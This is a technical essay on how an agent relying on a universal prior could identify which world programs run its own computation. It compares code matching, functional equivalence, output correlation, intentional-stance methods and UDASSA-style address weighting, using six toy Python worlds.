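# Locating an agent's computation inside the world programs of a universal prior

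## World programs, universal priors and the agent inside them

A universal prior assigns a starting probability to every computer program that could generate the world, with shorter programs getting more. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction, and it has since become a common way to model an ideal reasoner that begins with no special knowledge of its surroundings. In Solomonoff's setting the reasoner is outside whatever it predicts, but a real reasoner, such as a brain or a computer, is one of the processes that the world carries out. An accurate program for the world therefore includes the reasoner's own computation somewhere in its run, but doesn't label where.

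An agent that relies on such a prior must therefore work out which programs contain its computation, and when in the run that computation occurs. Researchers have proposed several criteria for this, which give different answers even on very small examples. Some involve comparing code or searching a world's history for the agent's data, while others require that the world's outcome provably depend on the agent's output.

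### Programs, weights and proofs

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer by running a program given to it as a string of bits. For a fixed universal machine, the universal prior gives each program p the weight 2^−|p|, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another weighs 1,024 times as much. The machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of another program, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. To predict the next bit, the reasoner discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, then gives each possible bit a probability in proportion to the total weight of the remaining programs that print it next.

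The weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed number of additional bits, so changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this guarantees little, because someone who fixes a sequence first can then choose two machines that make the ratio between its two probabilities as large as they like. This is a nuisance for an agent trying to locate itself, but it is a separate problem, because a different machine changes the weights of the worlds without settling which of them contain the agent.

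Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all. Suppose a program H could decide, for any program, whether it halts. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own source code and does the opposite of H's answer, looping forever if H returns "halts" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". Either answer about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. This is the halting problem, and it also affects the prior. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe Solomonoff's prior as computable only from below. A machine can raise its estimate of a string's probability by running more programs for longer, but in general it cannot compute how far the estimate is from the true value.

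Several of the proposed criteria use formal proof, usually in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms cover zero, successors, addition, multiplication and induction. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so a simple program can check it line by line. Numbers can encode the successive memory states of a program's run, which makes "A outputs 1" a statement about numbers. If A does halt with output 1, Peano arithmetic can prove it by writing out the whole run, though a much shorter proof often exists. For some programs that run forever, there is no proof that they never halt (assuming the axioms are consistent), since otherwise a search through all proofs would solve the halting problem.

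### AIXI and the Cartesian boundary

Solomonoff's reasoner only predicts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, also acts. At each step t the agent sends out an action a_t, and the environment sends back a percept e_t made up of an observation and a numerical reward. An environment ν takes the actions as input and gives probabilities for the percepts. AIXI mixes all the environments in its class, each with its prior weight w(ν). In the notation of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), the mixture is

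ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t),

where the double bar separates the percepts from the actions that the environment receives from outside. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in this mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) spells out in what sense that is optimal: no other agent earns more on average over all computable environments under the universal prior, though another may well do better in a particular one. AIXI is also uncomputable, and badly so. Leike and Hutter proved that no ordinary program can home in on its choices even by endless revision, although one can do so for a variant that settles for slightly less than the maximum reward.

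The double bar is important because it marks the agent as Cartesian, a term that comes from Descartes's separation of mind and body. The model keeps the agent apart from its environment and connects the two only through actions and observations. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare such an agent to a man playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. They contrast him with a player who is part of the game, has no well-defined controller, and may share the game with copies of herself.

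Situations that the Cartesian model cannot express are easy to construct. Soares (2015) describes one, the Heating Up game, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. An agent faces a box of prizes and can either take one prize or crack the box open and take ten, which requires a lot of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on how hard the agent computes as well as on its action, but the action channel carries only the action.

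One obvious repair is to let a single prior generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The history becomes one sequence, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on, and the agent predicts each percept by conditioning the universal prior on everything before it, including its own actions. An action now counts as evidence, since programs that would have produced it gain weight. But the process that chooses the actions is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the prior, so no hypothesis describes it correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, as though an adversary had picked the actions.

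Wyeth and Hutter use a simple test environment in which each percept repeats the action just taken. They prove that for some sequence of actions the predictor never settles on this rule. Its probability for the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least a fixed margin infinitely often, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture cannot fail in this way, because it gives the copying environment a fixed prior weight. Rescaling the universal prior at every step, so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1, largely fixes the problem. The predictor then learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

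The paper's negative theorem proves that one of the guarantees that made AIXI attractive does not carry over when the agent is part of its world. It does not prove that AIXI-like agents fail in that setting, because the harmful action sequence is necessarily uncomputable and nobody has shown that joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce one.

Joint AIXI doesn't have to find itself either, because its actions are by definition at the odd places of the sequence and its percepts at the even places. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambitious theory, whose hypotheses are "universes" that generate the agent's behaviour together with everything around it. The paper shows that the universal prior favours universes in which other agents resemble the agent, because a program can describe similar agents more briefly than dissimilar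 ones. But this agent doesn't have to find itself either, since it receives a history already sorted into its own actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter mention one model without this sorting, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, but are not convinced that it assumes enough to be useful. In that model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment.

### Programs with no channel for the agent

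A world program has no such channels. It takes no input, and running it generates a whole history of the world. Wei Dai introduced this framing of decisions in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that led to updateless decision theory. Dai's agent has access to its own source code and views the physical universe as a program that runs this code as a subroutine, or more generally as a mathematical object that contains the code.

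Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* models Newcomb's problem with a short world program due to Vladimir Slepnev. In this problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars into a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The world program has no parameters. It calls agent() once to decide what goes into the closed box and again to decide what the agent takes. Nesov stresses that the code of such a program completely determines its output, so any influence the agent has must come from inside the program. In this example, the agent's computation occurs in two places.

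Here the two places are easy to find because the code names the function. In general it does not, so we have to ask whether the run of a world program p includes the computation given by an agent's source code A, and if so, which parts of the run are that computation. A criterion is a rule that answers this question for any A and p. Soares raises the same question when he asks what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" an algorithm. He observes that almost no machines embed a given algorithm, and that intuitions about which ones do have been hard to formalise.

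### What depends on the answer

The first reason an agent needs a criterion for "A runs in p" is to learn from its own existence and observations. The natural update keeps the weight 2^−|p| for each world program in which A runs with the agent's present observations, drops the other programs and rescales the remaining weights. Without a criterion, the agent can't tell which programs to drop. Researchers call the general problem of how to form beliefs about a world that contains one's own computation naturalized induction. A bridge rule specifies which parts of a physical history are the agent's observations and actions. AIXI doesn't need one because its observation and action channels are already labelled, but an agent inside a world program does, and a more complicated rule takes more bits to specify.

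Soares adds that a predictor can be too large for the worlds it considers. A predictor that considers only worlds which run for at most t steps between observations needs more than t steps to consider them all, so it gives probability zero to every world that could contain it.

Second, the agent has to work out what its actions change. Dai's agent searches each world program for places that call its code on the present input, and traces what would follow from each possible output. Dai saw at once that looking for direct calls is not enough, because a world may contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output as the agent's code, or one that returns only the first bit of that output.

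The remaining reason is that an agent, or whoever builds it, may care whether its computation keeps running or whether other copies of it run elsewhere. Dai lets preferences range over the execution histories of programs, which is general enough to include such wishes, but treats translating wishes about the physical world faithfully into that form as a major open problem. A wish that A keep running has no definite meaning in p until someone specifies what counts as running A.

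Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that decisions can differ substantially depending on where one draws the line, at least for the two decision theories that philosophers discuss most. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, and causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal effects. Both start from probabilities over possible worlds given what the agent has observed. Oesterheld begins with five equally likely worlds. Two contain no agents, a third contains an agent but none with the right observation, and the last two contain an agent with that observation. The first three are ruled out, and the last two each get probability one half. This calculation is simple only because the example stipulates which worlds contain the agent.

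In Oesterheld's One Button Per Agent case, two similar agents with the same goals each sit in a room with a button. Agent 1's button adds 1 unit of value to the world, and agent 2's button removes 50. The reasoner knows that agent 1 is an instance of itself. If agent 2 also counts as an instance, a causal reasoner can't rule out being agent 2, so it doesn't press. If agent 2 doesn't count, the causal reasoner presses. An evidential reasoner doesn't press in either case, as long as the two agents' choices are strongly correlated.

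A second case, One Button Per World, is a problem for the evidential reasoner as well. The two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is real, and the stakes are as before. If the agent in world 2 counts as an instance of the reasoner, pressing is a mistake under both theories. If it does not, the reasoner's own existence rules out world 2, and pressing is safe. The question stops mattering only if world 2 has less than a fiftieth of the weight of world 1, because pressing is then worthwhile either way. Under a universal prior, this requires world 2's program to be at least six bits longer than world 1's.

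Oesterheld doubted that the question has an objective answer, because no test seems able to show whether a physical process implements a given algorithm. The post sketches a way to avoid the question, in which an evidential reasoner identifies with a fictitious computation outside every world and affects the worlds only by being correlated with them. That reasoner needs no bridge rule, but it has a serious drawback: it never presses the button in One Button Per World, even if world 2 quite obviously contains nothing like it.

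### Six test worlds

Small world programs let us compare criteria on equal terms. The agent program below is a stand-in that adds the numbers from one to a million and returns 1 if the total is even. The total is 500,000,500,000, so it returns 1. Any program that halts with output 0 or 1 could take its place, including one that deliberates about payments.

```
def A():                            # the agent program
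    total = 0
    for k in range(1, 1000001):
        total = total + k
    return 1 if total % 2 == 0 else 0

def calling():
    return 10 if A() == 1 else 5

def B():                            # same output as A, other code
    total, k = 0, 1000000
    while k > 0:
        total, k = total + k, k - 1
    return (total + 1) % 2

def rewritten():
    return 10 if B() == 1 else 5

def ignoring():
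    A()                             # runs A, discards the output
    return 7

def predicting():
    n = 1000000
    total = n * (n + 1) // 2        # the sum, by a formula
    bit = 1 if total % 2 == 0 else 0
    return 10 if bit == 1 else 5

def constant():
    x = 1                           # happens to equal A's output
    return 10 if x == 1 else 5

def counting():
    n = 1
    while True:
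        print(bin(n)[3:])           # empty, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, ...
        n = n + 1
```

The number a world returns is the payment, which counts as that world's outcome. The counting world never stops and has no payment. The verdicts on an ordinary reading are as follows.

| World | Does it run A? | Does the outcome depend on A's output? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling | yes | yes |
| Rewritten | yes, in other code | yes |
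| Ignoring | yes | no |
| Predicting | no | yes |
| Constant | no | no |
| Counting | no | no |

The ignoring world runs A without depending on its output, while the predicting world depends on that output without running A, so a criterion for one relation may be useless for the other. An agent that wants to know what it can change should consider the predicting world, even though none of the agent's own steps happen there. If the agent program were harder to analyze, the predicting world would need a more sophisticated method than a schoolbook formula, such as a search for a short proof of what A returns. The distinction between the predicting and rewritten worlds is also less sharp than the table suggests, because a predictor might skip all of A's steps or only half of them, and a detailed enough prediction amounts to running A.

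The constant world is included because its stored 1 matches A's output but has no other connection to A. The counting world is the most troublesome of the six. Its output eventually contains every finite bit string, including A's source code, a complete record of A's run in any encoding, and forged records in which A returns 0. Its program is also extremely short. If a program for realistic physics is 100 bits longer, which is surely an underestimate, the prior gives the counting world about 10^30 times as much weight. A criterion that accepts those printed records as runs of A would therefore put nearly all of the agent's belief in a world that only prints successive numbers.

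### Three standards for a criterion

A criterion is well defined if it gives exactly one answer for every pair of agent program and world program, without depending on an unspecified choice. Typical examples of such choices are the programming language, the encoding of memory states, and the required degree of similarity.

A criterion is resistant to spurious matches if it does not report A, or dependence on A, where on any reasonable view there is none. The constant and counting worlds test for this, as does the ignoring world if the criterion is about dependence. The set also needs the calling and rewritten worlds, because a rule that always returns "no" would pass the other tests.

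Computability comes in degrees. A question is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer. An example is whether a world program prints 101 within its first thousand steps. A question is semi-decidable if some program halts with "yes" whenever that is the answer but may otherwise run forever. Whether a world program ever prints 101 is semi-decidable, because one can run it and wait. No ordinary program can reliably confirm that a world program never prints 101, but a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers any halting question correctly, could settle this with a single query. Some questions, such as whether a program prints infinitely many ones, require a stronger oracle.

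An ordinary program can approach in the limit whatever a machine with a halting oracle, the first level of oracle, can decide. The program gives a provisional answer, revises it finitely many times and ends up right, but it can never signal that its answer is final. Leike and Hutter set this level of computability as the most an ideal agent may require, on the ground that an ideal beyond it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

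## Matching the agent's program text or its input-output function

The most direct way to look for an agent program A in a world program p is to search p for A's source code. Under the strictest criterion, A runs in p if p contains that code verbatim and calls it.

Occurrence is easy to check. A's source is about 120 characters long, so a simple program can compare it with every stretch of that length in p and stop with the right answer. Calls are harder, because a call that appears in the text may never happen:

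```
def dormant():
    if 1 + 1 == 3:
        A()
    return 7
```

The program text of this world includes A's definition and a call to it, but the call is dead code, meaning the run never reaches it. A criterion based only on the text accepts this world, which is a spurious match because A is never executed.

Compilers detect simple cases like this one, but no method detects them all. Suppose p runs q and then calls A, where q is any program that has no input and doesn't use A. Then p reaches the call exactly when q halts, so a general test for whether a world ever executes A would also be a general test for halting. Execution is still semi-decidable, so the criterion stays within the limit that Leike and Hutter set for an ideal agent.

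A worse fault is that the criterion fails to find the agent in the rewritten world. There, B does the same additions as A in the opposite order, with a different kind of loop, and no stretch of B's code matches A's. An agent that relied on matching text would conclude that it does not exist in that world and ignore a payment that depends on its output.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes the same weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Tennenholtz studied a version in 2004 in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, IsMeBot, cooperates only with an opponent whose code is identical to its own. Two exact copies get 2 each, but if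 somebody adds a comment to one copy, or writes one in C++ and the other in Python, both defect and get 1 each. Players can use identical code as a signal if they have agreed on it beforehand, but no such agreement exists with the programs in a universal prior.

Those programs may well contain no recognisable source code anyway. A short program for a world like ours would presumably consist of physical laws and a starting state, with computers and brains developing only during the run. A's text would then be absent from the program even if A runs somewhere in the history. Searching the history for the text is no better, because the counting world eventually prints A's source, and a computer that runs A may hold only a compiled version.

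One can loosen the criterion by ignoring comments, spacing and variable names. The search remains decidable, but it still misses B. Allowing for reversed loops or rearranged tests would catch more rewritings, but the list of allowances would keep growing with no obvious place to stop. The alternative is to ignore the text and compare what the programs compute.

### The same function

Under the loosest criterion, A runs in p if some part of p computes the same function as A, meaning it returns the same output as A for every input. The stand-in agent takes no input, so let A(n) be a version that adds the numbers from 1 to n and returns 1 if the total is even. The original agent is A(1000000).

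No general method can make this comparison, because of a theorem Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). The theorem concerns sets of whole numbers, each specified by a program that lists its members. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no program can always tell from the listing program whether the set has the property. In the usual modern version, no program can decide a question about which function a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

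Suppose a tester could decide whether any given program computes the same function as A(n). Take any program q without input and write a program f that runs q, throws away the result and then returns A(n). Then f computes the same function as A if q halts, and never returns anything if q runs forever. Testing f would therefore show whether q halts, and no program can determine that for every q.

Rice proved the same result for functions that always return a value, so the trouble isn't limited to programs that get stuck. To see this here, let g(n) run q for n steps. If q has not halted by then, g returns A(n), and otherwise it returns the opposite bit. This program always halts, and it computes the same function as A exactly when q never halts. If q halts at step 5,000, then g agrees with A on every input up to 4,999 and disagrees from then on. Since q could halt at any step, no fixed number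 of trials would be enough to show that g and A compute the same function.

If a program and A both always halt, one can confirm that they differ by trying inputs until their outputs differ, but no such procedure can confirm that they are equivalent. A halting oracle could decide this by determining whether the search for a difference ever stops. If a part of the world program might not halt on some inputs, the question requires a stronger oracle, and the criterion exceeds Leike and Hutter's limit. An agent could also consider only parts it can prove equivalent to A, but it would miss some equivalent parts that it cannot prove equivalent.

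In practice, undecidability may not matter much. Rice noted that special methods exist for particular functions, and an agent with a limited lifespan can receive only finitely many inputs. If a part is sure to halt within a known time on each of them, trying them all shows whether its outputs match the agent's.

The easiest test compares values only on the input that the world actually supplies, which makes it far too weak. In the constant world, the line x = 1 passes because it has the same value as A(1000000). The line n = 1, which starts the counting world's program, passes for the same reason. An agent with a longer output would produce fewer accidental matches in most worlds, though not in the counting world.

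The table treats each world as a complete program that includes the definitions it uses. For the middle criterion, the input n takes the place of the number that fixes the length of the sum.

| World | A's text occurs and runs | Some part computes A(n) for every n | Some part equals A's output once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling | yes | yes | yes |
| Rewritten | no | yes | yes |
| Ignoring | yes | yes | yes |
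| Predicting | no | yes | yes |
| Constant | no | no | yes |
| Counting | no | no | yes |

Sameness over all inputs accepts both the predicting world and the ignoring world, so it corresponds neither to running A nor to depending on A, although it looks like the best of the three.

### What counts as a part

The middle column also depends on which pieces of a program we count as parts and where we say a part takes its input. The predicting world calculates the sum in the body of the program, with n set to a million, rather than in a separate function. It "computes A(n) for every n" only if we imagine replacing the million with other numbers. That is natural here, but the choice is less clear in the constant world. If we treat its stored 1 as replaceable, we get a function that returns whatever it receives, and if we treat it as fixed, we get a function that always returns 1. The world's run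 is consistent with both readings because it involves only one value.

One could define a part as a stretch of consecutive lines. A program of 100 lines has 5,050 of these, so a search is feasible, but it would miss a world that interleaves A's steps with other steps. A broader definition allows any selection of memory cells and any rule for reading an output from them, but then the rule itself can perform the agent's computation. For example, A(n) returns 1 exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 on division by four, which means that n's last two binary digits are 00 or 11. The counter in the counting world goes through every whole number from 1 upwards, so a rule that checks the counter's last two binary digits gives A(n) for all of them, and the counting world passes.

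The same difficulty arises in work on recognising agents in physical systems. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) acknowledges that before deciding which physical systems are agents, we may need to explain how to obtain a candidate system from a closed universe and what type of object the candidate is.

### Lookup tables

Suppose a world contains a table that stores an answer for each n up to some limit. Within that limit the table has the same input-output function as A(n), but it doesn't perform any addition. Philosophers have debated whether a much larger table of this kind could think.

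Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that converses by typing and stores every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is finite because a typist can produce only finitely many strings in an hour. At each turn the machine finds the stored conversations that begin like the present one, picks one at random and types its next line. It replies as sensibly as a person would, but Block compares its intelligence to that of a toaster, because its programmers worked out all the replies beforehand. He holds that intelligence depends on how behaviour is produced as well as on the behaviour itself, and by the same standard a table of A's outputs is not A.

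McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes this. The table would need about 10^17,500 entries, but McDermott accepts the impossible size for the sake of argument and considers how it could be produced without a team of people acting out every conversation. McDermott starts with a program that accurately models a person's thinking for an hour. A compiler could unroll its loops, replace each step that reads a message with a separate branch for every possible message, and carry out in advance any calculation that no longer depends on anything unknown. McDermott proves that steps like these, which don't change the program's behaviour, can turn the model into the equivalent of Block's table. If the original program had mental states, McDermott sees no plausible point in the series at which it would lose them.

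This is an argument about intelligence, and one can resist it by holding that the mental states fade gradually. But applying the same steps to the calling world has a stricter consequence for locating A. A compiler can carry out the million additions in advance, which reduces A to the single line "return 1". If it then replaces the call with its result, the calling world becomes the constant world. A criterion whose answer never changes under such steps must therefore give the same answer for both worlds, and it will be wrong about one of them. The all-inputs test distinguishes them only because it treats the length of the sum as replaceable, and the compiler has removed that number. Any criterion that gets both worlds right must consider how a program reaches its result.

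The universal prior reduces the problem for large tables. Listing 1,000 arbitrary yes-or-no answers takes about 1,000 bits, but A's answers follow a pattern that a much shorter program can generate. Worlds that contain the table from the start therefore get less weight than worlds that compute it as they run, whose histories include the process that produced the answers, either A's own additions or some shortcut. But a table with one entry takes only one bit, so the prior does not protect against the constant world.

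### Correlated outputs

A reasoner can also compare outputs without deciding what each part would do with other inputs. In *Naturalized induction*, the post that contains the two button cases, Oesterheld considers the idea that a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. This would be one way to build what Rob Bensinger calls a phenomenological bridge, a link between an agent's mental states and the physics of a world model. The idea is behaviorist because it ignores everything inside the process. *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017), published on Oesterheld's blog, is named after this kind of approach.

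A's output is a fixed number, so the correlation has to come from a reasoner's uncertainty about it. A reasoner that has not yet worked out A's output considers, for each process in a world model, how much learning that output would change its expectations about the process's result. It then ranks the processes by the size of this change, and the highest-ranked are the best candidates for being A.

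Suppose the reasoner gives even odds to A returning 0 or 1 and knows that B always agrees with A. B's output is then perfectly correlated with A's, so the rewritten world passes. The constant world fails because the reasoner is already certain that x is 1, and learning A's output would not change that. This improves on comparing single outputs, but the result now depends on what the reasoner knows. A reasoner that has not noticed the relation between B and A will miss the rewritten world, and one that has already calculated A's output will find no correlation because it has no uncertainty left about A.

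*Naturalized induction* rejects output correlation as a full solution, mainly because two processes can have matching outputs and very different "subjective experiences". Its example is insertion sort and merge sort. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and puts it in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and then merges them. Both produce the same sorted list, but for 1,000 items insertion sort may need almost 500,000 comparisons and merge sort about 10,000.

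Comparing outputs can't distinguish two sorting methods that return the same list. How much this matters depends on why the agent wants to find itself. If it only wants to know what its output affects, confusing the two methods does no harm, because anything that depends on the sorted list comes out the same. If it cares whether its own computation continues, replacing one method with the other might matter a great deal, and comparing internal states could detect the replacement.

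A second objection to the ranking is that the dependence between two uncertain quantities is in general not a single number, so it is unclear how to turn it into a degree of implementation. Suppose A's output consists of two bits, with all four possibilities equally likely. One process always copies the first bit correctly and puts 0 for the second. Another returns A's full output three times out of four, and otherwise one of the three wrong answers at random. The second process ranks higher by how often the whole output is right (75% against 50%), but the first ranks higher by how much information it gives about A's output (1 bit against roughly 0.8).

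The post notes that requiring perfect correlation would avoid ranking. But it would also exclude a predictor that matches the agent's choice 99% of the time, even though an agent facing Newcomb's problem would be unwise to ignore that predictor.

### Looking for goals when the code is unknown

All the criteria so far start from a known agent program or its outputs. Other methods start with a physical system and look for anything that behaves as though it had a goal. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

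Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies the idea to cellular automata, which are worlds made of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. The aim is ethical: to add up how well a history satisfies the preferences of every agent in it, when nothing in the world marks the agents. A structure, written str, is a finite set of cells together with their states, and str@i is the event that this structure exists at time step i. A utility function u gives every history of the world a number. The probability that u is the structure's goal follows from Bayes' theorem:

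P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i).

The first factor, P(str@i | u), measures fit as the probability that an approximately rational being who wanted to maximise u would choose to place this structure in the world at step i. The prior P(u) measures the simplicity of u, and Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's prior. P(str@i) is the structure's overall prior probability.

Suppose a set of cells could hold 1,000 different structures. A constant utility function rates all histories equally, so an agent maximising it would pick each structure with probability 1/1,000. An agent with a goal that exactly 10 of the structures serve, all equally well, would pick each of those 10 with probability 1/10. Finding one of them therefore favours the goal over indifference by 100 to 1. If the goal takes 5 more bits to describe than the constant function, the prior favours the constant function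 by 32 to 1, and the goal still wins by about 3 to 1. If it takes 10 more bits than the constant function, it loses by about 10 to 1. A goal invented so that only the observed structure serves it would fit 1,000 times as well as indifference, but singling out one structure among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which cancels the gain.

The welfare of a structure in history h is the sum of P(u | str@i) · u(h) over all utility functions u. Oesterheld then adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. This sum includes all sets of cells, so nobody has to decide which ones are agents. The hope is that rocks and random patches will get high probabilities only for constant utility functions, which don't affect comparisons between histories.

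This deals with the problem of parts by brute force, but even a patch of 100 cells contains about 10^30 sets of cells at every step. Oesterheld acknowledges that the full sum is uncomputable, may not converge and can depend on the order of its terms. The fit factor also requires a definition of rational choice, which decision theorists still dispute. Trivial agents with trivial preferences would be spurious matches, and Oesterheld warns that they might dominate the total and that this is hard to check when nobody can compute the sum.

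*Agents and Devices* (2018) makes a related comparison for a given system. It calculates the subjective probability that the system is an agent rather than a "device", its term for anything that isn't an agent. A system that switches goals can still count as an agent if the switches are rare. The method avoids Oesterheld's sum over all sets of cells because it starts with a given system, but someone has to draw that system's boundary first. The probability also depends on the observer's prior knowledge and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation.

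Another approach is to ask whether a system can be consistently interpreted as an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* does this for decision problems in which an agent can't observe the full state of its surroundings. An interpretation assigns beliefs about hidden states to each internal state of the system, and includes a model of how the hidden states change and produce the system's inputs. The beliefs have to change as Bayesian reasoning requires, but the hidden states need not correspond to anything in the real world. One system may therefore have several consistent interpretations, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats all of them as of interest. This is harmless if the question is only whether a system can be understood as an agent, but an agent looking for itself would have to choose between interpretations, which is one more choice that the criterion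 leaves open.

Neither Oesterheld's method nor these later ones assume that the agent's code is known, so they can't establish that what they find is A. An agent that knows its own goal could look for structures with the same goal, but many different programs can share a goal, including programs that give different outputs. The methods might not even detect the stand-in agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as something that would act differently if it knew that its actions had different consequences. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. But if we swap the payments of 10 and 5 in the calling world, A still adds up its million numbers and returns 1.

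## Finding the agent's data at an address in the world

An agent that can't recognise its own code in a world program still has data that it can quote exactly, such as everything its camera has recorded so far. It can look for worlds whose history contains this data and treat the directions for finding it as part of the hypothesis. The directions take the form of an extractor, a program that reads a world's history and returns the data at one place in it. A world program p and an extractor q locate the data s if q, run on p's history, returns s. The pair has the weight

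2^−(|p| + |q|).

To work out how likely a world is, the agent adds the weights of all pairs that include that world and locate s, then divides by the total for all worlds. An extra bit in the address therefore reduces a pair's weight as much as an extra bit in the world's program. If one world's program is 10 bits shorter than another's, but its address for the data is 15 bits longer, the first world gets 1/32 of the second's weight.

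Wei Dai proposed this kind of weighting on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and Hal Finney later wrote short summaries of it. It is called UDASSA, after the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) and the absolute self-selection assumption, under which observers regard their present moment of experience as a random sample from all such moments. The universal prior makes moments with short descriptions more likely to be sampled. Paul Christiano set out the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, where a description of his experience consists of the laws of the universe and where to find him in it. By then, Dai had abandoned the approach in favour of updateless decision theory.

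Marcus Hutter (2010) applied similar accounting to physics in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He argues that a complete theory has to include the observer's location as well as the laws, and that we should compare theories by the combined length of both. Otherwise a very short theory on which everything happens somewhere would beat any theory that makes predictions.

### The counting world in bits

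The counting world is a theory of that kind, since it eventually prints every finite string. Let K(s) be the length of the shortest program that prints s. We can turn any pair that locates s into a single program by adding a fixed piece of code, c bits long, which runs p, passes its history to q and prints the result. This program prints s, so it can't be shorter than K(s):

|p| + |q| + c ≥ K(s), and therefore |p| + |q| ≥ K(s) − c.

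The constant c is the same for all worlds and all data, so a very short world program helps only if the address is also short, and in the counting world it isn't. That world prints s when its counter reaches the number whose binary form is a 1 followed by s, so specifying the address amounts to specifying s.

Suppose the counting world takes 100 bits, a program for realistic physics takes 1,000, and finding the agent's camera within the physical history takes another 1,000. (A thousand bits could be enough for this last step, since about 820 bits can pick out any point in the past of the observable universe to the nearest Planck length and Planck time, though the extractor must also turn what is there into camera data.) Suppose also that the camera has recorded a million bits, all of which follow from the physics. The physical pair is then 2,000 bits long, while the counting world with a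 plain numerical address needs more than 1,000,100 bits.

A shorter extractor for the counting world could contain the physics program and the camera's address, calculate s from them, and then wait for the counter to reach s. The total would then be a little over 2,100 bits, which still makes the counting world about 2^100 times less likely than the physical one. If the physical pair is close to the shortest description of s, no extractor can reduce the total much further. The criterion therefore makes the spurious match less likely but doesn't exclude it.

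The comparison depends on how much data the agent has. With only 200 bits of data, the counting world and a plain address together take roughly 300 bits to specify, so they far outweigh the physical pair. The two pairs have equal weight at about 1,900 bits (240 bytes) of data, which a camera records almost at once. But a reasoner with very little data would be badly misled.

A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* makes a similar point about the Library of Babel, an imaginary library containing every possible book, where giving a book's location takes as much information as writing the book out. The commenter worries that our universe may be somewhat like this if physics has many branches, because specifying the right branch could take as much information as the simple laws save. Christiano expects a net saving, but neither calculates the description lengths.

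### Many places with the same data

If a world contains the data in several places, each place has its own extractors, and their weights add up. Christiano concludes that two simulations of a brain should count for twice as much as one. However, splitting one computer into two doesn't add any addresses. If a computer's wires are two atoms thick, an address can already point to either layer before someone separates the layers into two computers with wires one atom thick.

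The weight depends on how densely copies occur as well as on how many there are. *The presumptuous philosopher* distinguishes two ways of specifying an observer: giving its location in space and time, or searching for observers of a certain type and picking one from the list. If a world has V equally accessible locations and N of them contain the data, each address takes log₂ V bits, so the N addresses together contribute a weight of N/V. Doubling both the size of the world and the number of copies leaves this weight unchanged. In the list version, V is the number of observers the search returns.

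Density matters for Boltzmann brains, which form by chance when particles in a very old universe fall into the arrangement of a brain, complete with false memories. In some cosmological theories they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, so if every brain with your memories counts equally, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Christiano argues that weighting brains by description length avoids this conclusion, even in an infinite universe. If one place in 2^1,000,000 contains a Boltzmann brain with the right memories, all such places together get a weight of about 2^−1,000,000, however many there are. An ordinary brain with an address of about a thousand bits gets a far larger weight, about 2^−1,000.

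The same rule has odd results for ordinary copies. One commenter asks whether "the nearest person to" a supermassive black hole would be a shorter address than plain coordinates. If so, an agent running on two identical computers, only one of them near such a landmark, should think it far more likely that it is the copy near the landmark. If that copy's address is 10 bits shorter, the agent should think it 1,024 times as likely.

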